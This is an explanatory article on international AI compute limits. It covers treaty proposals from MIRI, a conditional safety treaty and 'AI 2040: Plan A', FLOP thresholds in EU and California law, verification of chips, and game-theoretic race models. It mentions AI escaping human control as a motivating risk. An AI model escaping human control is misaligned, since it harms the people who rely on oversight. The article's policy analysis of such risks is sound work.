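# International limits on AI compute: incentives to join, verification, and the effect of better algorithms

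## What an international limit on AI compute would involve

An international limit on AI compute would be an agreement between states to cap or supervise the computing power used for artificial intelligence. In this field, "compute" means both that computing power and the chips that supply it. People who propose such limits want to slow, stop or at least monitor the development of AI systems that might help someone build a biological weapon, set off a war between great powers, or escape human control. The agreement and the bodies and checks that support it make up a compute-control regime.

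No binding international limit on AI compute appears to exist as of November 2026. That month, Martin and Kelly (2026) were still arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that regulators could constrain frontier AI (the most capable current systems) in ways that outsiders can verify. The accord that President Trump and the heads of six US companies signed in September is not legally binding even within the United States, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

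### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets those numbers. The developer runs examples through the model, and software calculates how far each output is from the desired one, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training on trillions of words of text, the model can write code or answer exam questions. Inference comes after training, when the weights stay fixed and the model answers users' requests.

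Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that perform many multiplications and additions at the same time. Analysts usually count these chips in "H100-equivalents", converting other chips according to their performance relative to Nvidia's H100. Because the same chips can do both jobs, an inspector cannot tell by looking at them whether they are training a new model or running an existing one.

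A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in a number format common in training, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a thousand H100s running for a month perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2, which came out four years earlier. The GPT-4 run would take 20,000 H100s about a month.

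### Why regulators look to compute

Developers make better models by using more compute, better data and better algorithms (the methods and software used in training). Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. A regulator would also struggle to measure how much of either a developer has. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites other researchers' view that algorithms are hard to quantify and that there is no standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data.

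AI chips are physical objects that are expensive, draw power and have to be shipped. The literature often describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that an authority can find it, deny it to someone, and count it. Very few firms make the chips. Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Ownership is nearly as concentrated, if the rough figures in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) are right. They put about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union.

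A rule based on compute can also apply before a dangerous model exists, because developers plan large training runs well ahead and know roughly how many FLOP they will take. A model's capabilities often become clear only after training or release, and by then someone may have stolen it.

All of this makes compute convenient to regulate, but it doesn't show that compute is what matters. The link between compute and capability rests on "scaling laws", the observed pattern that models trained with more compute and data perform better, fairly predictably. Nothing guarantees that this pattern will continue. Belfield writes that the case for his own compute-based institutions would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many distant sites.

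### The tasks of a regime, and what stands in the way

An international regime would have to set a limit, get states to join, count their chips, check what the chips are used for, revise the limit as technology changes, and respond to breaches. This would be difficult because a state may gain by staying out while others limit their compute, no tested method yet proves that members comply, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

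A limit is usually a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run, get approval for it, or not carry it out. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the highest threshold is ten thousand times the lowest. Some of that spread comes from different aims, and some from the fact that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede this about the threshold they chose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Better algorithms are a problem even before anyone has signed, because a threshold that suits this year's training methods will allow more capable models next year.

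States are hard to bring into an agreement because staying out is attractive. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think an agreement between the United States and China that wasn't enforced on other countries would last until the next-closest developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. If those guesses are right, the two countries could start a limit by themselves, but it would need more members to last long.

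Members then declare their chips and data centres, and inspectors begin counting them. In arms control, the party that must show it complies is called the prover, and the party that checks is called the verifier. New chips are easier to count because they come from a handful of factories. Chips already sold are harder, and the verifier cannot wait for new production to make them a small share of the world total. The danger of a covert project, meaning AI development on chips hidden from the regime, depends on how many chips it has, whatever their share. The lack of a tested method first becomes a problem here, because inspectors can visit every declared data centre and still not know what was left undeclared.

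Inspectors face a similar obstacle when they check how members use the declared chips. They need to learn enough to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary inference, but the party being inspected will not want a rival's inspectors to see its model weights, training methods or customers' data. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. Scholefield and colleagues likewise consider hardware-based checks the least ready of the available methods, and note that owners might have to refit or retire chips already in use.

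The regime can lower its compute limit as algorithms improve, but each reduction is harder than the last. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run 1/243 the size would reach the same capability after five years. To keep up, the limit would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters of chips, and eventually consumer computers. The alternative is to restrict research into algorithms, which has its own drawbacks.

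All three obstacles matter when a member may have cheated. The evidence may be a false alarm, and without a proven method of checking, the other members can't quickly find out. They must then decide whether to punish the suspected cheat, wait, or leave the agreement and resume development before the suspect gets too far ahead. If algorithms have improved in the meantime, members have less time to decide.

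Negotiators would have to settle many of the terms of a limit together, including how to verify it. A government is unlikely to accept a limit before it knows how inspectors would check it, and a limit that nobody can check is of little use to the other parties.

### Three proposals with different aims

How strict the checks must be, and how long they must last, depends on what the limit is for. Three published proposals differ considerably.

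Scholefield and colleagues' own recommendation, published in March 2025, is a conditional AI safety treaty. A developer could cross the compute threshold without breaching the treaty, but the model would then be examined by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several states have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise the threshold, and would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If an institute found an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Private auditors would examine the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use. Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military as well as civilian models, and say it needs both the United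 States and China. They reject the exemption for a joint international laboratory that several other proposals contain.

This is the least restrictive of the three if the industry's models turn out to be safe, but it relies most on the tests. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A worrying result may not show that a model is dangerous either, since a model that answers biology questions well may still not help a novice make a weapon. Under the treaty, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows when they determine that it does. This leaves a gap for models that have not been shown to be either safe or dangerous, and there could be many of them. Members would also have to trust one another's verdicts, because each institute may get deep access only to models from its own country.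 In early 2025 China had no official national institute, only several bodies doing similar work.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take a much darker view. Researchers at this nonprofit think that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition with a joint Executive Council. Members would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than some models already in use required, and monitor training above a lower threshold. They would also restrict research on better algorithms. They would find existing chips and move them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody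 could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using today's models. The coalition would first use export controls and sanctions against non-members and members that cheat, and could then disrupt a dangerous project directly.

Part of the argument for stopping early is that once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, the regime must police inference as well as training, which requires far more intrusive checks. The paper lists the plan's drawbacks: lost benefits, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and powers that a government could abuse. To be acceptable at all, the plan would also leave the chips in existence, which creates a large risk because a state that withdrew could start training quickly. If members had instead dismantled both the chips and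 the industry that makes them, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The halt would end when, among other things, research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had a record of success going back years.

The third proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", lets compute grow. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario of an AI catastrophe, released it in July 2026. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group does not expect anyone to prevent superintelligence for good and wants the world to be ready for it.

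In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the plan, giving his own opinion, explains how it would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the group's estimate), and move them all into data centres that the other side may audit. Companies would continue training models there under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. Inspectors would therefore need to know much more than whether a training run is too big. The plan would require developers to publish what happens in their research clusters, including how they train their models, though customers' use of AI would have more privacy.

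Growth in compute creates a danger that the MIRI draft mostly avoids. Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan's lead author, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he would make the growth reversible by giving each side kill switches over the other's new data centres, so that a breakdown would destroy what the parties had built under the deal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred to keep compute scarce without restricting improvements to algorithms, and guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

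Plan A and the MIRI draft disagree most about time. One argument in the Astral Codex Ten post is that arms control agreements tend to fall apart, so a deal must achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues object to short pauses in general, on the grounds that nobody knows how long alignment will take and five years might well be too few. The historical evidence does not settle this. The post's main example is the series of nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow that ended in 2026, but those treaties lasted for decades, so they support a long halt about as well as a short one.

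*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more basic difficulty with Plan A. The plan describes in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's compute, but hardly covers how the two would decide what to forbid. In the scenario's example, a dispute over a new training method ends with the two presidents threatening and shouting at each other until one gives way. The critic doubts that a government would put much of its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. That seems a fair defense of Plan A over having no agreement, but it seems to give little reason to think anybody would sign it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

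## Choosing what to limit and where to set the limit

Two governments need something to measure before they can agree on what to forbid. They could limit the FLOP used in one training run, the number of chips at one site, the total number of chips in a country, or what a model can do in tests. Several proposals combine two or more of these limits.

### What a treaty could measure

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip performance, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. A model's capability rises with its total training compute, and a small cluster can train the same model as a large one if it runs for long enough. A limit on FLOP per run therefore restricts dangerous capability more directly than a limit on chips per site. But an inspector can count chips on a visit, while checking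 FLOP requires some record of what the chips did over weeks or months. Using both limits makes sense because a small enough cluster can't finish a forbidden run in a reasonable time.

A limit on total chips requires the least knowledge of how the chips are used. It also restricts inference, which a training limit does not. But the owner can use every permitted chip to train a single model. A country that kept 100,000 H100s to answer users' requests could switch them all to training and perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, a hundred times what MIRI would allow.

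People worry about what models can do, and Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from making a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues propose testing at intervals during training, which would help. But testers can miss abilities they don't know how to draw out, and further training can add new ones after a model has passed.

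A late test matters less if the treaty allows risky models under supervision. Compute can then serve only as a filter, as Pistillo and colleagues describe it, to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Test results then determine what happens to those models.

### The case for and against FLOP

The main argument for limiting FLOP is practical. Developers know a run's approximate total in advance, so they are unlikely to exceed a limit by accident, and outsiders can in principle check the total afterwards. Large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a threshold can be set high enough to exempt universities and small companies.

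Training compute is only loosely linked to capability. A model with better data and algorithms can beat one trained with more compute, and the same amount of compute doesn't indicate the same danger in every field. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for general models but only 10²³ for models of DNA or RNA.

Scaling laws can't supply the right limit either. As MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, these laws predict a model's "loss", roughly how badly it guesses the next word in text it hasn't seen. A given loss is hard to translate into an ability such as doing AI research without help. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly.

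People can also disagree about which compute counts toward a model's total. In distillation, for example, a developer uses a large model to write training examples for a small one. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another proposal for stopping short of superintelligence, would count the training compute of both models toward the small one's total. When a later developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further for some purpose), the proposal would add the model's original training compute to that of the fine-tuning. Without rules like these, a developer could keep a run under the limit by moving part of the work elsewhere. The proposal would leave out discarded trial runs if people used their own judgment to decide which to discard.

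Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written in 2024, makes a broader objection. American law regulates banks partly according to their size, and banks generally want to grow. AI developers, by contrast, want to use less compute for a given result because compute costs money, so a threshold rewards them for something they were going to do anyway. The government then has two bad options. If it keeps raising the threshold, the rule covers only the largest firms, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities without crossing it. If it leaves the threshold alone, the rule eventually covers much of the industry.

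This is a good argument against relying on a compute threshold for years to decide which companies to regulate, but a weaker one against a ban meant to cover the whole industry. A ban would worsen the incentive problem, though, because developers that can't use more compute have a stronger reason to improve their methods. MIRI proposes restricting that research too, and allowing only techniques from an approved list in the runs that inspectors monitor. Some shortcuts would still escape these rules. Hyperdimensional cites Sakana AI, a Japanese company that merged existing open models into one that scored better than either of the originals. Merging takes so little compute that it would probably fall below every limit in the MIRI draft.

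### MIRI's numbers

Besides banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft sets several lower limits. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, give officials supervised access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without permission. Post-training (further training of a model after its initial training) would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP. Owners would also have to register clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, has the same numbers.

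Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it was a little below what some models near the state of the art had taken to train by August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. They expected a year or two to pass before any agreement took effect, and wanted to leave room for algorithms to improve in the meantime. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars.

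The post-training limit applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it might stop people from improving them much. The 10²² FLOP limit is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by mistake, and models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless.

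The draft has to define a cluster, or an owner could avoid the limit by spreading chips over several rooms. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same job. A cluster is also too large if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is the memory of 16 H100s. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed that limit.

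MIRI admits that it chose these limits without knowing where the danger begins. It describes them as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough to train a dangerous system with the methods available when the agreement starts, and that 10²² FLOP won't be enough with methods people develop illegally afterwards. If a dangerous system needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, a single H100 could train it in about three days, and no limit on compute would be of much use.

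### How long an illegal run would take

The cluster limit is there to make illegal training slow. How slow depends on a simple formula:

training time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

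An H100 can perform at most 989 × 10¹² FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, so sixteen H100s can perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶. If every chip ran at full speed without a pause, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about 63 million seconds, or 731 days. At 40% utilisation, the same run would take about 1,830 days, or five years.

MIRI's article on the thresholds gives a figure of 730 days without stating the assumptions behind it. The commentary in the draft agreement gives them as 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers gives the same speed as full utilisation with 16-bit numbers. Under the draft's definitions, each 8-bit operation counts in full towards the limit. Two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a skilled cheat using 8-bit training, and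 five years for someone using 16-bit numbers at ordinary efficiency.

The cluster limit protects the ban on large training runs much better than the ban on large post-training runs. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to start, in about a week on MIRI's assumption and 18 days at the slower rate. Someone with a downloaded model and an unregistered cluster of this size, which is legal, could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, or six months at the slower rate.

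A cheat could also split the work among hidden sites. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months at 40% utilisation if the slow connections between them didn't slow the work, though in practice they would. The draft forbids this arrangement, since the chips would be working on the same job, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were connected.

### Low limits and high limits

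A lower limit covers more of the runs that might be dangerous, but a cheat needs fewer chips to break it, and fewer chips are easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals and estimates how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes. Four of the proposals name a level above which training would be illegal. MIRI's 10²⁴ is the lowest, and two others use 10²⁷. The table combines the paper's estimates with the formula above, assuming 40% utilisation.

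| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in about ten months | Chance of finding an undeclared site of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | Very poor: it fits in a shipping container |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | Poor: its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Good, unless the owner is hiding it |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | Very good, though not certain if the owner is hiding it |

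MIRI proposes a limit of 16 H100s, though it concedes that this "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It says it gave ease of monitoring little weight in choosing the numbers, because a limit set too low wastes a lot of useful AI, but one set too high could be fatal.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would give up considerable benefits, because a company could not train a replacement for many of the language models that people were already using in 2025. The draft allows exceptions to the limit for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, but officials would have to decide which projects qualify and monitor them.

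I find MIRI's reasoning persuasive only if members mostly comply. If a state can break a low limit with a container full of chips, it might get ahead of the states that obey. A higher limit would permit more dangerous models but would bind everyone roughly equally. Which limit is safer depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs.

### Thresholds already in law

Governments have already written FLOP thresholds into law, but a developer that crosses one only takes on extra duties and can continue training.

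The European Union's AI Act uses two thresholds for training compute. According to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a model generally counts as "general-purpose AI" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer then has basic duties such as documentation. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk, so its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives the 10²⁵ figure in its text as of July 2026. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't belong there.

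Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that they will meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

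California's SB 53, which is now in force, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold.

MIRI would therefore forbid training at a tenth of the compute level where the EU presumes a systemic risk, and a hundredth of the level where California's rules begin. This suggests how far governments would have to move. It doesn't show that MIRI's limit is too low, since the laws have a different aim and lawmakers had no better information about where danger begins.

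The EU threshold also shows how quickly a fixed number becomes outdated. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). EU governments and outside experts had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't promised one.

### What a training limit misses

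A threshold on training compute works best if developers put nearly all their compute into one long initial run and the model changes little afterward. Developers follow this pattern less closely than they used to. They now use a good deal of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. They also let models use more compute at inference by reasoning at length before answering.

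The rules for post-training vary widely. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company can't find or estimate that figure for a model in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). MIRI's limit is much stricter. For DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the EU threshold would be 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while MIRI's is 10²³.

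How much this matters depends on what post-training can achieve compared with longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns, based on two OpenAI charts of its o1 model's scores on AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Using 100 times more compute at inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

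Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do. But it is cautious about the 10,000 figure, because the charts have few data points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. In another, much smaller experiment, changing the reinforcement learning method more than doubled the rate of improvement. Epoch also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference.

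Both views pose a problem for a training limit. If Ord is right, a limit on post-training blocks the less efficient route and leaves the more efficient one open. If reinforcement learning is more powerful than he thinks, much depends on the 10²³ limit, which a cheater can reach in months on an unregistered cluster.

Limiting inference directly is possible but awkward. *Keep the Future Human* suggests a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running an AI system, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. This cap might stop one enormous system but would do little about a smaller system that reasons for a long time. The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models, and its research restrictions don't cover methods such as prompting, which improve a model's performance without changing its weights.

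Inference is also getting cheaper. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, although it warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 to run today would cost $500 in two years. If only a government could afford some dangerous use of an existing model when the treaty began, someone with too few chips to have to register them might be able to afford it later.

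## Why a state may gain by staying out

Whether a state gains by staying out of a limit depends on how dangerous the AI is and on what its government expects its rivals to do.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to limit their AI development or race. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and higher is better. If both limit, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 8 from its military and commercial lead, and the other gets 0. If both race, they spend a lot and neither pulls ahead, so each gets 3.

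Racing is then the better choice for A whatever B does. If B limits, A gets 8 by racing and only 6 by limiting. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by limiting. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both limited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to limit doesn't solve it, because each state still does best by breaking its promise.

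The choice changes if racing can cause a disaster that hits both states. Say the disaster would cost each of them 20, and its probability is 15% if one state races and 25% if both do. The expected cost to each state is then 3 if one races and 5 if both do. Subtracting these costs gives new payoffs:

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

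If B limits, A now does best by limiting too. If B races, A still does best by racing, since −2 is better than −3. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone.

So A has to guess what B will do. Call A's confidence that B will comply p. A's expected payoffs are:

limiting: 6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3

racing: 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2

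The two are equal when p is one half. Restraint therefore pays only if A is at least 50% confident that B complies.

That 50% depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the probability of disaster were 30% with one racer and 40% with two, A would need to be only 20% confident. If the probabilities were 7.5% and 12.5%, half the original figures, the payoff from racing alone would be 6.5 and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Even if only one government believes the lower figures, it will race whatever the other does, and the other, if it knows this, does better by racing too.

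An agreement can fail because a government doubts the danger, or because it believes in the danger but does not trust its rival to comply. Inspections help with this distrust but do little to persuade a government that doubts the danger.

### Races in which safety costs speed

Real developers also choose how careful to be, not just whether to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, where taking more care slows a team down.

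Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and some maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

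Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. They do this for different assumptions about what the teams know. Putting µ = 2 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
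| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. More surprisingly, so does knowing how capable the other teams are. When every capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival, with an enmity of 1, chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. It might be more careful if it didn't know the rival was so close.

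In Armstrong and colleagues' model, some team always finishes the race, and teams cannot agree to stop. The results are therefore more useful for explaining why a race is dangerous than for predicting whether states would accept a limit. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams merge, build trust, or make agreements that move them away from the equilibrium.

They also assume that the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, they set its chance of winning as:

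P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

In this formula, e is the constant about equal to 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% when m is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by taking less care over safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publicly known capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may take greater risks. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is very decisive, at a decisiveness of about m = 6 in the example they plot. They also find that both states take more risks if the eventual loser can cause a disaster too, because each then gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

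Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, and the United States, which thought it was far behind, built long-range missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. In the satellite race, the two rivals could see that they were close, and after the Soviet launch of Sputnik the United States sped up a program it had neglected. These cases fit the model, but they were picked as illustrations, and four or five cases can't show that information was the deciding factor.

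This implies a problem for a compute limit, because declaring chips reveals to a rival how close the two states are. If the agreement then collapsed, the race that followed might be more reckless as a result. But inspections also show whether a state is complying, and in the two-state game that knowledge makes restraint possible. Neither of these models includes a limit to comply with, so they are weak arguments against inspections.

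### Why outsiders can do better than members

When more than two states are involved, another reason for a government to stay out is that the others may limit compute without it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. A country harmed by a violation can take the violator to the International Court of Justice, but can't make it appear or accept a punishment. The treaty therefore has to be in each member's interest at all times.

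The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published a worked example of Barrett's model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. When one country cuts pollution, all ten benefit equally, but that country alone pays, and each further unit costs more to cut. Countries that join the treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

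With ten countries and no treaty, each country gets a net benefit of 3,800. If three countries join a treaty, each member gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would get 20,000, but a country that then left would get 32,600. The treaty therefore ends up with three members and achieves about 12% of the gain in total net benefit that full cooperation would bring.

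Because countries meet repeatedly, they could all threaten to stop cutting forever if anyone cheated, but the threat isn't believable. After someone cheated, everyone would gain by forgiving the cheat and starting again, and the cheat knows it. FAO explains that if the threat were believable, it would hold any number of countries together, provided they value next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. When Barrett allows only threats that countries would carry out, large treaties survive mainly where they ask members to do little more than they would have done anyway.

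One reason to be more hopeful about AI than about pollution is that very few countries have the chips and companies to compete at the frontier. In the model, cooperation is easier when only a few countries are involved. If the United States resumed training because China had cheated, that would matter to China, whereas a small country's retaliation over pollution hardly affects anyone.

A country's departure can also do more damage to an AI agreement than to a pollution treaty. When a country leaves a pollution treaty, it adds a little pollution, but the other members' cuts still do some good. A country that leaves an AI agreement might build the dangerous system by itself, which could undo everything the members had achieved. If only three of ten countries took part, a pollution treaty would still be a modest success, but an AI agreement might achieve nothing if one of the other seven had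 enough chips.

### The case that restraint is in a state's own interest

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a state would gain nothing by staying out, because superintelligence would threaten its builders too. A government that believed this would see a halt as self-protection rather than a sacrifice for the common good.

The two-state game partly supports the argument. Suppose the probability of disaster is 90% whether one state races or both do. Racing alone is then worth −10 to A, compared with 6 for mutual restraint, and A should limit its compute if it thinks there is at least a 16% chance that B will comply. The required confidence doesn't fall to zero because, if A is sure that B is racing, disaster is likely anyway and A loses little by racing too. A real government in that position might try to sabotage B's project, an option the game leaves out.

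Research on climate change suggests that the size of a shared danger matters less when nobody knows where the danger begins. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (the climate paper) considers a case in which warming becomes catastrophic past a known point and the largest emitters must all cut emissions to avoid it. Each of them then has a selfish reason to cut, provided it trusts the others to do the same. If nobody knows where that point is, the prisoner's dilemma returns, because a little more pollution probably won't be what causes the catastrophe.

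Laboratory experiments show the same pattern. Players invest their own money to keep their group on the safe side of a dangerous threshold. According to a review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups usually succeed when they know the threshold, and coordination collapses when they don't. Players still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Governments have spies and inspectors that laboratory players lack, but they face a similar problem. The danger point for training compute is just as uncertain, so a government can always tell itself that the next model, only slightly larger, will be fine.

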